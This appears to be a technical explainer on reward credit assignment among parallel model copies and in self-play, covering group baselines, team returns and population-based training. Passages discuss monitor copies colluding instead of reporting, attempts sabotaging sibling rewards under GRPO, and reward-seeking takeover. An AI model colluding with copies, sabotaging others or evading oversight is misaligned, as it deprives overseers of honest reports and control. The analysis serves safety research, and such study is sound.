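# Episode boundaries in self-play and among parallel instances of the same model

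## Copies, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a scoring procedure gives the result a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that well-scored behaviour becomes more common. The textbook case has one agent in one environment, but developers also run several copies of a model together. Each copy, or instance, is a separate running process with its own context, but all of them use the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. When copies share an environment, each copy's actions change what the others see and how well they score, so it is no longer obvious which scores training pushes each copy to improve.

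Suppose two instances of a coding model, A and B, are working in the same repository. A has to write a module that reads data files, and B has to write a report generator on top of it. A test suite scores each instance on its own part. A could hand over code that passes its tests but is hard to build on, or it could use a few more steps to write clear function names and a page of documentation. If the extra work lowers A's score by 0.1, because it leaves less time for A's own bugs, and raises B's by 0.5, their combined score rises by 0.4. Would training teach A to do the extra work?

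That depends on which scores the training algorithm attaches to A's actions, even when the repository, model and tasks are the same. If it attaches only A's score, the documentation lowers the reward by 0.1, and training will tend to eliminate it. If it attaches the sum of both scores, the documentation raises the reward by 0.4, and training will encourage it.

### From reward to behaviour

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening page of a beginners' course on reinforcement learning, defines most of the vocabulary. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action, given the state of the world or the part of it the agent can observe. A reward is the number that follows a step. The return is the total reward over a sequence of states and actions, which the course also calls an episode. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies these terms to language models: the text so far is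 the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action, and the model's probabilities for the next token are the policy. The reward typically arrives only once, for the complete response.

The training algorithms that matter most here are policy gradients, and their rule is short: make actions that preceded a high return more likely. The algorithm lets the model act, records the return R, and then for every action taken shifts the weights in proportion to

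R × ∇ log π(action | state)

Here π(action | state) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and ∇ log π is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. A larger return produces a larger change in that direction. The course notes *Policy Gradients* acknowledge that this rule is crude, since it applies a single return to every action in the sequence, including earlier ones that had no effect on that return. Only averaging over many runs separates the useful actions from those that happened to occur in high-return runs.

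Practitioners usually subtract a reference value, the baseline, from the return before they apply the rule. The difference, called the advantage, is an estimate of how much better the action did than the policy's average in that situation. Actions that did worse than expected then get a negative advantage and become less likely.

A Markov decision process models a single agent with states, actions, a reward function, probabilities for the next state and a distribution of starting states. A Markov game extends this to several agents that act on one shared state. The next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward. When several agents use the same weights, they share a policy, and a single update changes them all. In self-play, a model trains with or against current or past copies of itself, as when a chess program plays both White and Black. One side's gain in chess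 is the other's loss, whereas the two coders in the repository could both do well.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith found that the word "episode" does not establish how far an agent's concerns reach. *Scheming AIs* (2023) is his long report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training to gain power later. He needed to know which consequences training pushes a model to care about, so he separated two ideas.

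The intuitive episode is the natural-looking unit that the designers call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimize. Its length depends on which of the action's consequences causally influence the updates. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be far shorter than six months, but it cannot be longer, because nothing that happens after 1 July can influence an update.

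The unit a designer calls an episode often matches the span over which training pushes the model to optimise. In a game, the reward comes at the end, the board then resets, and nothing in one game affects the next. But a designer can pick the unit badly. Someone who calls the prediction of a single token an "episode" might wrongly conclude that a language model never learns to look further ahead. As Carlsmith understands it, the standard architecture lets training favour computation that helps with later tokens too.

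His main example is an agent that can each day either take +1 for itself or give +10 to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. If every agent gives, everyone after the first gets 10. If every agent takes, everyone gets 1. If training pushes the agent to give, the day is not the incentivized episode, even though the designers call it an episode.

Giving leads to more reward over the whole run, but Carlsmith thinks at least some algorithms, including plain policy gradients, would not reinforce the habits behind it overall. He describes his own grasp of the matter as hazy. After a gift, today's agent gets 10 if it gives and 11 if it takes. Without a gift, it gets 0 if it gives and 1 if it takes. Taking earns 1 more in both cases, so training pushes towards taking on both kinds of day, and today's update doesn't reinforce whatever yesterday's agent did to raise today's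 reward.

He leaves open whether an agent that cannot tell good days from bad might learn to give, because giving on a good day could earn far more than it expected. The arithmetic is mostly reassuring. Suppose half the days are good and the agent gives half the time, so its average return is 5.5. Giving on a good day earns 10, which is 4.5 above average and would by itself reinforce giving. But giving on a bad day earns 0, which is 5.5 below average. Over both kinds of day, giving averages 0.5 below the average return and taking averages 0.5 above it. Yesterday's gift adds the same 10 to either choice, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

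It drops out only because, under a fixed policy, today's choice is independent of yesterday's. Some other learning rules lack this protection. An outer loop, a selection step that copies whole learners with good results and discards the rest, also lacks it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports this finding about outer loops from the experiment behind Carlsmith's example.

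### Copies that act at the same moment

Carlsmith defines his boundary by time. In the repository, neither agent comes later than the other. A and B start and finish together and receive their scores within the same hour, so any stretch of time that contains A's reward also contains B's.

The dilemma is almost the same after this change, however. Suppose two copies, A and B, choose at the same moment either to take +1 for themselves or to give +10 to the other. B's choice adds either 10 or 0 to A's return, and A's choice doesn't affect which. If each copy's actions are credited only with that copy's return, taking again earns 1 more than giving.

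Shared weights are not enough by themselves to sustain cooperation here. Both instances' rewards update the same network, but each update is computed from one instance's actions and that instance's return. When A's documentation helps B do well, the algorithm reinforces what B did in its own context, such as calling A's functions correctly. Writing the documentation is credited with A's return, which went down.

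*Fitness-Seekers*, a Redwood Research essay on AI systems that pursue whatever training selects for, suggests defining an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. This fits self-play and parallel instances better than a definition based on time. An episode need not match a transcript. If a model does a task and then gets a separate reward for honestly confessing any cheating, the task and the confession are two episodes. A dozen transcripts that contribute to one shared score form a single episode.

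This leaves two tests to put to any arrangement of copies:

- Does the update on one copy's action count the other copy's reward?
- Can the one copy's action change that reward?

These answers can differ even in ordinary language-model training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a method that samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other responses as the baseline for each. With two responses, the advantage of the first is R₁ − R₂, so the other copy's reward enters the update with a minus sign. GRPO, a widely used relative, also scores each response against the average of its group.

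Subtracting the baseline is normally harmless because the answers come from separate runs that cannot affect each other, so it only reduces noise. According to the textbook, the method stays unbiased because the baseline does not depend on the action being evaluated. That no longer holds if the two runs share a repository, because A can then improve its advantage by breaking B's build. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case in which GRPO would select for a run that found a way to sabotage its siblings' rewards.

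The table lists the possibilities for A and B. The credit weight is the factor that multiplies B's reward in the update on A's action.

| Arrangement | Credit weight | Can A change B's reward? | Direct pressure on A regarding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sandboxes, own scores | 0 | No | None |
| Shared repository, own scores | 0 | Yes | None; costly help disappears |
| Shared repository, summed scores | 1 | Yes | Help when the total rises |
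| Separate sandboxes, each score minus the other's | −1 | No | None |
| Shared repository, each score minus the other's | −1 | Yes | Hinder B |

The second row is the risky case, because the two copies could do better together but the algorithm doesn't push them to discover this. Writing about a closely related situation, Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would raise performance, and "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. They warn that a seemingly innocent change to the learning algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive.

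### Why the boundary matters

Developers may want to use one instance of a model to monitor another and report misbehaviour. How well this works depends partly on whether the monitor has a stake in the other instance's success. Redwood Research argues that a monitor that seeks only reward on its own episode probably won't collude, because covering for the other instance earns it no reward and risks a low score if the case is a training example. The argument weakens once attacks become too subtle for developers to recognise, since the monitor then has no reason to expect a reward for reporting them.

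If the pair receives a joint reward for finished tasks, a report that stops the work also lowers the monitor's reward, so training has given the monitor a reason not to report. The same joint reward would make A write the documentation. In general, training on a joint reward gives an agent a reason both to make sacrifices for other copies and to collude with them, whereas an agent trained to ignore other copies' rewards has no trained reason to do either.

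The size of the episode also matters. A model that collects its reward after building one small piece of software has little opportunity to do anything drastic beforehand. Redwood Research considers a takeover in pursuit of reward much more plausible if the model treats an entire deployment as one long episode.

A narrow reward still doesn't guarantee narrow behaviour, partly because copies may reason alike and know it. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent +1 in this episode and takes 10 from the agent in the next. An agent that values only the present episode should press it. But if all of them press, each agent after the first ends up with −9, and if none do, each gets 0. An agent confident that its predecessors thought as it does might therefore refrain, even if it doesn't care about its successors. A comment under that post predicts that policy gradients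 would train such cooperation away in agents that seek reward, provided that training includes similar enough multi-agent situations. That is a sensible expectation, but it depends heavily on training including those situations.

The other reason is that training can produce goals wider than anything it rewarded. In Carlsmith's example, a model is rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It could learn to want coins within ten minutes, or to want coins for all time. As long as both goals lead to the same behaviour in those ten minutes, they earn the same reward, and training may produce the wider one because it is simpler. Training penalises the wider goal only when it makes the model give up reward inside the window. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem would score poorly if it spent them writing an appeal for the world to solve the problem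 some day.

Similarly, training might give copy A the goal of getting its own module to pass, or the goal of getting the whole repository to work. The two goals earn identical scores when the copies work in separate sandboxes. A developer can find out which one the model has learned only by setting tasks where helping copy B would set back A's work on its own module.

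## Two copies in a one-round game

A one-round game is about the smallest setting in which a copy loses something by helping another copy. Two copies of a model, A and B, choose at the same moment, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. A copy that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 3, while defecting changes neither score. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the defector gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each copy scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but each scores 2 points more if both cooperate than if both defect.

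Both copies use the same weights. To keep the algebra short, let the whole model be a single number θ. Each copy cooperates with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. At θ = 0, p is 0.5, and a larger θ makes cooperation more likely. The copies make separate random draws, so one can cooperate while the other defects. Training can only raise or lower θ.

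### Own return or team return

Under the policy-gradient rule, the update for A's choice is a return multiplied by ∇ log π. In this model, ∇ log π is 1 − p when A cooperates and −p when A defects. At p = 0.5 the four possible outcomes are equally likely, so the expected update to θ is the plain average of the updates from each outcome.

| A | B | A's return | Both returns added | ∇ log π for A's choice | Push from A's return | Push from both returns |
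|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 4 | +0.5 | +1 | +2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.5 |

An own-return estimator multiplies each copy's action by that copy's return only. It pushes θ by −0.25 per copy, towards defection. A team-return estimator multiplies the action by the sum of the returns and pushes θ by +0.5, towards cooperation. (Some implementations use the mean of the returns, which halves the push to +0.25 and leaves the direction alone.)

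At other values of p, the two pushes are −p(1 − p) and +2p(1 − p). Neither changes sign, so from any starting point own-return training drives the rate of cooperation towards zero and team-return training drives it towards one.

Under own-return training, a round of mutual cooperation raises θ, but θ's overall direction depends only on the average change across rounds, as with the good days in Carlsmith's example. B cooperates just as often when A defects as when A cooperates, and the rounds where A defects and B cooperates lower θ by 1.5.

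### Moving both copies at once

The −0.25 is odd because training on A's own return lowers θ, even though a higher θ would raise that return. Both copies take their probability from θ, so raising θ makes both of them more cooperative. A's expected return, without counting B's, is −p + 3p = 2p, and its slope with respect to θ is 2p(1 − p), or +0.5 at p = 0.5.

To see where the difference comes from, write V(x, y) for the expected return of a copy that cooperates with probability x while the other cooperates with probability y. Here V = −x + 3y. A change in θ moves x and y together:

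total derivative = (∂V/∂x + ∂V/∂y) × p(1 − p) = (−1 + 3) × 0.25 = +0.5

The own-return estimator keeps the −1 and drops the 3. It treats B's choice as something that affects A's return but that the update on A's action can't change. To recover the 3, the algorithm would also have to multiply A's return by ∇ log π for *B's* choice.

In a symmetric game, this is equivalent to crediting A's choice with B's return, so the total derivative and the team-return push are both +0.5. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves more generally that when K responses in a group can affect one another's rewards, the true gradient of their mean reward credits each response with the rewards of the whole group.

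So "raise the model's average return" and "reinforce each copy according to its own return" are the same instruction only while the copies can't affect each other. Which one a developer should want depends on who the model will meet. If its partner will always be a copy of itself, 2p is its real score, and own-return training makes that score worse. Against a partner whose behaviour really is fixed, defecting does earn 1 more. (The extra term here exists because A and B already share weights; terms for another agent's learning step are a different addition, for agents that learn separately.)

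### Why zero-sum self-play needs the omission

In another version of the game, each copy can either take 1 from the other or leave it alone, and p is the probability of taking. V(x, y) is then x − y. The own-return push at p = 0.5 is +0.25, towards taking. The two returns always add up to zero, so the team-return push is zero. The total derivative is also zero, because two copies that take equally often gain nothing on average, whatever p is.

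This holds for every symmetric zero-sum game. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) defines a game as symmetric if N is M with its rows and columns swapped, and zero-sum if N = −M, where the matrices M and N hold the first and second player's payoffs. If a game is both, swapping the rows and columns of M flips the sign of every entry. When both players use the same policy, swapping them therefore flips the sign of the expected return but also leaves it unchanged, so it must be zero. Because this is true for every θ, the gradient of the expected return with respect to θ is also zero.

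A chess program that plays itself, taking White and Black equally often, scores half the points on average whether it plays like a beginner or a grandmaster. The average score therefore contains no information about how to improve, and the program can learn from self-play only if training treats the other copy as part of the environment.

In the simplest arrangement, which Hernandez and colleagues call naive self-play, every player always uses the latest policy. If the opponents were frozen copies instead, the learner would face an ordinary single-agent problem. Own-return training in naive self-play treats B as frozen when computing A's contribution to each update, but the update then changes both copies.

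That can make training cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, training pushes a policy that plays too much rock towards paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that policy gradients in self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

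The same researchers then found much better results in practice than this suggests. They trained agents on five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves, and measured how much a worst-case opponent could win from each agent. Over 7,000 runs, methods built on game-theoretic algorithms did not outperform well-tuned general-purpose policy gradients. The successful policy gradients included terms that keep the policy somewhat random and limit the size of each update, so the results don't show that the bare rule works. Leaving out the other copy's reward ruins cooperation in the giving game, but a chess program must leave it out to learn from playing itself. The same trade-off applies to language models that play against themselves.

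### Credit weights

Let w(i, j) be the credit weight of copy j's reward in the update on copy i's action. The push on i's action is then proportional to

Σⱼ w(i, j) × (effect of i's action on j's reward)

For an own-return estimator, w(i, j) is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so w is the identity matrix. For a team-return estimator that uses the sum, every entry is 1. In the giving game, cooperating changes A's reward by −1 and B's by +3, so the weighted change is −1 with own-return weights and +2 with team-return weights. Multiplying by p(1 − p) gives the −0.25 and +0.5 in the table.

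Once copies can affect each other, every weight matters, including any that the developer never chose deliberately.

### Baselines that compare copies with each other

Group-relative methods bring in weights of this kind. When GRPO scores G parallel attempts against their mean return, attempt i's advantage is

Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G)/G

Collecting terms gives Rᵢ a weight of 1 − 1/G in attempt i's advantage and every other attempt's return a weight of −1/G. With G = 8, an attempt that raises another attempt's reward by 1 without changing its own lowers its own advantage by 0.125. Reducing another attempt's reward by 1 raises it by 0.125. This follows from the formula, not from observing a training run.

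Usually the negative weights have no effect on the expected update. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, derives this update for GRPO. The other attempts' returns drop out because the attempts are independent, leaving the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1 − 1/G.

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) states that a baseline does not change the expected gradient if, given the text so far, the information in the baseline is independent of the next token. This condition rules out later feedback that the attempt itself generates, but allows the rewards of other, independently sampled attempts. The condition fails when attempts interfere with one another.

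Attempts that share an environment's bad luck pose a much milder problem than attempts that can influence each other. In *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), all attempts at a task face the same schedule of random disturbances, such as tool failures and rate limits, but the model's own choices remain independent. The attempts' rewards are correlated, but no attempt can lower another's reward. Subtracting the mean reward of the other attempts still gives an unbiased gradient.

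*When Rewards Depend on the Group* derives the bias that arises when attempts do influence one another. It divides the consequences of a response into the reward the response itself earns and the reward it brings to the rest of the group. The true gradient of the mean reward gives the second part weight +1, while plain REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, gives it weight 0. If the baseline is the mean reward of the other K − 1 responses, the weight is −1/(K − 1). GRPO multiplies everything by (K − 1)/K, which gives the same −1/K as above. The theorem establishes the direction of the bias, but how often models find ways to affect their siblings is an empirical question.

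The full version of GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take eight attempts that each score 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and suppose that an attempt passes along with four of the other seven:

| Effect on the others | Passes in the group | Return minus mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.375 | 0.77 |
| One failing attempt now passes | 6 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
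| One passing attempt now fails | 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

With pass-or-fail scoring, the division changes the size of the incentive but not its direction. It also introduces a bias, even among isolated attempts, because the divisor depends on every reward in the group, as *ViRA* (2026) points out. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that this bias varies with the policy. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) concerns a different bias, in estimates from responses that it assumes are independent. Both biases are distinct from the incentive to sabotage.

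The weight of −1/8 is small, and it shrinks as the group grows, but it applies once for each sibling an action affects. If an attempt lowers the rewards of all seven others by 1 each, say by crashing a server they all use, its advantage rises by 0.875, the same as if it had earned 1 more through its own work. An attempt can also raise its advantage by lowering a single sibling's reward by 1, as long as doing so reduces its own reward by less than 1/7.

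If the two copies in the giving game form a group of their own, the push towards defection is even stronger. A's advantage is half the difference between the two returns, so the weights are 1/2 and −1/2, and the push at p = 0.5 is −0.5, twice as strong as the own-return push. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the baseline in effect turns a game in which both copies could gain into one in which each can gain only at the other's expense.

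| Estimator | Weight on own reward | Weight on the other's reward | Push towards giving | Push towards taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Team return (sum) | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Own return minus the mean of both | 1/2 | −1/2 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Own return minus the other's | 1 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |

A developer can easily remove the negative weight by using a constant baseline or one from other tasks, or by running eight separate games and comparing the eight copies that play A's part. *ViRA* notes, for a different application, that a group-based method has to decide which attempts form a group. Here, that decision determines whether training rewards sabotage. But removing the negative weight only restores the own-return estimator, which pushes the copies towards defection. Getting them to help when helping lowers their own return requires a positive weight,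 which can come from a team return or from the counterfactual baselines that some team methods use.

### One player who cannot remember

Game theory has an older model of several decisions that all come from one policy. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an absent-minded driver who must take the second exit off the motorway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. He therefore needs a single rule for both exits, much as two copies with identical contexts have a single policy.

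Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If he continues with probability q at each exit, his expected payoff is 4q(1 − q) + q², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at q = 2/3. Randomising helps because getting home requires two different actions in situations he can't tell apart.

The puzzle arises once the driver is on the road. Suppose he can't randomise and has planned to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, and calculates that leaving is worth 2 on average, while sticking to the plan is worth 1. He has learned nothing unexpected, yet he wants to change his mind. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting do involve different considerations, but that a careful analysis contains no inconsistency.

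In one resolution that Piccione and Rubinstein explore, the driver treats himself at the other exit as a "twin-self" whose behaviour is fixed. If he follows the optimal random plan, he should assign a probability of 3/5 to being at the first exit. Leaving and continuing are then both worth 8/5, so he has no reason to deviate. They also mention a 1957 reading by Isbell that is closer to the case of model copies than the forgetful driver is. In it, the decision maker is an organisation of many agents with the same interests, who act at different moments under common instructions.

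*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea directly to software. If users run the same program in many places, it can be useful to treat all the running instances as a single agent that lacks access to some of its own information. The paper compares two ways for such an agent to evaluate a change of action. An agent using causal decision theory assumes that only its present decision changes, while one using evidential decision theory assumes that the same change occurs wherever it faces an indistinguishable situation.

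Tewolde and colleagues show that causal and evidential reasoning agree for small changes. The first-order effect of shifting every decision together equals the causal value of the action, weighted by how often the agent expects to face the decision. Gradient steps are small changes, so both kinds of reasoning give the same direction. The difference between −0.25 and +0.5 therefore can't be explained by saying that own-return training corresponds to causal reasoning and the total derivative to evidential reasoning.

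They disagree in the giving game because the two copies have separate payoffs, while the forgetful player has only one. If both copies receive the summed return, cooperation by A alone adds 2 and cooperation by both adds 4, so cooperating looks worthwhile either way. With separate returns, A loses 1 if it cooperates alone and gains 2 if both cooperate. Two copies with shared weights are therefore something like one forgetful player only if they also share a reward.

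Even then, one player can get stuck on an inferior plan. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, always choosing action C earns 0, while mixing L and R equally can earn 5/4. The player gets a payoff only by choosing L the first time and R the second. Departing from C just once therefore earns nothing, so the gradient there is zero even though changing both choices can earn more. Tewolde and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) with showing that the best overall plan always passes the causal test, but this example shows that inferior plans can pass it too.

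*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends both tests to games between several forgetful players. Such games are the natural model when two companies' systems interact and each consists of many copies.

### What shared reward guarantees

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove a more reassuring result about copies with a common reward. If training has found a shared policy that can't be improved by a small change made by all copies at once, then no single copy can raise the team's reward by switching to any other behaviour.

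The argument is by contradiction. Suppose no small shared change can improve the policy, but one copy could help the team by switching to some action alone. If both copies shift a tiny probability ε onto that action, the chance that exactly one switches is about 2ε, and the chance that both do is about ε². When ε is small enough, the expected gain from single switches outweighs any expected loss from both switching. The small shared change therefore improves the policy, which contradicts the assumption.

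The theorem requires that all players receive the same payoff and that swapping the copies doesn't change the game. Copies with different starting positions still qualify if each is equally likely to get any position. The policy must also be able to move a tiny amount of probability onto any single action. A bell-curve policy over continuous actions can't do that, and Emmons and colleagues expect learned probability distributions to be a harder case. If the payoffs are nearly equal, the guarantee holds approximately.

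With a team return, the giving game meets these conditions. Full cooperation is the best shared policy, and neither copy can improve the total by defecting. With separate returns, full cooperation is still the best shared policy, but either copy could gain 1 by defecting. Full cooperation is then not an equilibrium, even though it maximises the model's average score, and training each copy on its own return moves the model away from it.

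The guarantee is limited to departures by one copy at a time. Emmons and colleagues imagine two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. The best shared policy is for each taxi to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi tosses a coin, the team averages 1.5 whatever the other does, so neither taxi can improve the result alone. They could earn 2 by changing their policies together so that one taxi goes to each group.

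The same problem arises in games other than the taxi example. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, whenever the best shared policy involves randomising, some small change that treats the copies differently would improve it. They then searched for good shared policies in randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. Depending on the size of the game, 36% to 60% of the best policies they found could be improved this way. In games built so that everyone does best by choosing the same action, none could.

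The coin toss is optimal only because nothing distinguishes the taxis. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that a team game always has an optimal strategy without randomness when no player confuses two of its own decisions on the same path. A developer can meet this condition by writing a different role into each copy's context. The weights stay the same, but the policy can now send "taxi 1" home and "taxi 2" to work. Under a team return, an even coin toss for both is then unstable. If taxi 2 becomes slightly more likely to go to work, the gradient makes taxi 1 more likely to go home, and the difference grows until they split the passengers.

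## An agent that plays its own later self

In the giving game, A and B choose at the same time. If the copies instead act in turn, and each one's choice affects the next one's reward, the game tests whether training pushes an agent to make sacrifices for its later self. Carlsmith's example of agents that take or give each day is based on this test, which was run by Krueger and colleagues. They describe it as part of the first published method for testing experimentally which incentives a learning algorithm leaves hidden.

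At every step the agent cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on that choice and on the choice it made one step earlier, which it can't see.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that defects on a fraction d of its steps averages a reward of −d/2 per step, which ranges from 0 if it always cooperates to −1/2 if it always defects.

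The policy is a single number, as in the giving game, and the agent learns by REINFORCE. The discount factor, γ, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The return is the present reward, plus γ times the next one, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. Cooperating therefore changes the return by −1/2 + γ, which is positive only if γ is above 1/2. Here γ is the credit weight on the next self's reward, and Krueger and colleagues set it to 0, so the agent should learn to defect.

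Defection is also what the designers want here. They were concerned about systems such as news recommenders, which can improve their scores either by predicting clicks better or by changing the audience until its clicks are easy to predict. A learner that responds only to its present reward has no incentive to change its future audience. In the test, a learner passes if it keeps defecting and fails if it cooperates more often than it defects. Plain REINFORCE passed almost every time.

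### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which runs many learners in parallel. Each learner has its own weights and its own learning rate, the setting that determines how far an update moves the weights. Each plays in its own copy of the game and keeps learning by REINFORCE. After a fixed number of steps, the interval, an outer loop intervenes:

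1. It ranks the learners by performance.
2. It overwrites the weights and settings of the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%.
3. It makes small random changes to every learner's settings, but not to the weights.

The learners then continue until the next interval ends. Many methods for tuning a learning algorithm adjust only its settings. PBT also copies weights, so it can select a cooperative policy directly. Developers have a reason to want this feature, because in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), copying both weights and settings gave better results than copying either alone.

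With the outer loop in place, the same short-sighted learners often cooperated, even though the reward table and discount factor had not changed. Cooperation was more common with larger populations, where an unusually cooperative learner is more likely to appear and spread, and with shorter intervals, because the outer loop runs more often. The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* found 20 to 40 learners enough for strong and consistent gains on Atari games, so the largest populations tested are well beyond what a developer would need for ordinary tuning.

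A second test, which didn't involve a game, had the same outcome. The learner had to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so zero was the best guess for each. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other on the next step. Ordinary training didn't produce learners that used this, but PBT with large populations often produced learners that made a worse prediction on one step to get an easier one on the next.

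### How selection finds the cooperators

One explanation is that the outer loop works over a longer horizon than the learners do. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing PBT with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the policy to raise the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. This fits the reward table, where steady cooperation over T steps loses T/2 and gains T − 1, because the benefit of the last step arrives after the interval ends. The net result is a loss of 1/2 at T = 1 and a gain from T = 3 onward.

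This can't be the whole explanation for PBT, because PBT produced cooperation even with an interval of 1. Its outer loop also doesn't plan ahead, since it ranked learners by their reward on the interval's final step, not their total over the interval. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes PBT as greedy and notes that it can lead to poor performance later in training.

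Krueger and colleagues propose that it picks up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its present reward is likely to be higher. Take one learner that cooperates 90% of the time and another that cooperates 10% of the time, and suppose their policies stay put for a few steps:

| Reward on a given step | 90% cooperator | 10% cooperator |
|---|---|---|
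| 1/2 (defects after cooperating) | 9% | 9% |
| 0 (cooperates after cooperating) | 81% | 1% |
| −1/2 (defects after defecting) | 1% | 81% |
| −1 (cooperates after defecting) | 9% | 9% |

The cooperator and the defector are equally likely to get the best score, and equally likely to get the worst. Otherwise, the cooperator nearly always gets 0 and the defector nearly always gets −1/2. Ranking them by their reward on a single step therefore favours the cooperator, even though cooperating on that step lowered its score.

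Krueger and colleagues also give an example with five learners that always cooperate, an interval of 1 and no REINFORCE at all. Learner 1 switches to defection, scores 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over learner 2. On the next step learner 2 scores 1/2, but learner 1 is now defecting after its own defection and scores −1/2. They say that the cycle then repeats. Following the reward table further, the defectors actually die out:

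| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | What the outer loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects: 1/2 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperate: 0 | Copies learner 1 over learner 2 |
| 2 | Defects: −1/2 | Defects: 1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | Copies one defector over the other |
| 3 | Defects: −1/2 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates: −1 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 again |
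| 5 | Cooperates: 0 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 2 |

A defector gains for one step and then faces the state it left behind. But the same rule also protects a population of defectors, because a lone newcomer that cooperates scores −1 on its first step, comes last, and disappears before it can benefit. With an interval of 1, selection can preserve existing cooperation but can't easily start it. In the experiments, the starting policies were random, so there was usually some cooperation to preserve, while REINFORCE kept pushing every learner towards defection. Whether selection or REINFORCE had the stronger effect depended on the population size and the interval.

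### Cooperation without selection

To isolate the correlation, Krueger and colleagues removed the outer loop and switched the learning rule to Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With γ = 0 and no view of the previous action, the two estimates are the agent's average reward so far on steps where it cooperated and on steps where it defected. The agent ignored these estimates on 10% of steps and chose at random.

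If the previous action had nothing to do with the present one and each was equally common, the average for defecting would be 0 and the average for cooperating −1/2. The agent would defect. More generally, the reward table gives

average for cooperating = (share of cooperations that follow a cooperation) − 1

average for defecting = (share of defections that follow a cooperation) − 1/2

Cooperating looks better than defecting whenever the share of cooperations that follow a cooperation is more than 50 percentage points higher than the share of defections that do. REINFORCE avoids the problem because it compares the two actions under a single current policy, so both are equally likely to follow a cooperation and the gap is zero. Q-learning's averages mix steps from periods in which the agent behaved differently. Most cooperations come from cooperative periods, so most of them follow another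 cooperation.

The gap can sustain itself. While the agent is cooperating, an occasional random defection pays 1/2 and raises the average reward for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the agent starts to defect on purpose. The first defection pays 1/2, but each further one pays −1/2, so the average for defecting soon falls back below the average for cooperating. The agent then returns to cooperating, which earns −1 once and 0 after that. The single −1 barely changes an average taken over hundreds of cooperations.

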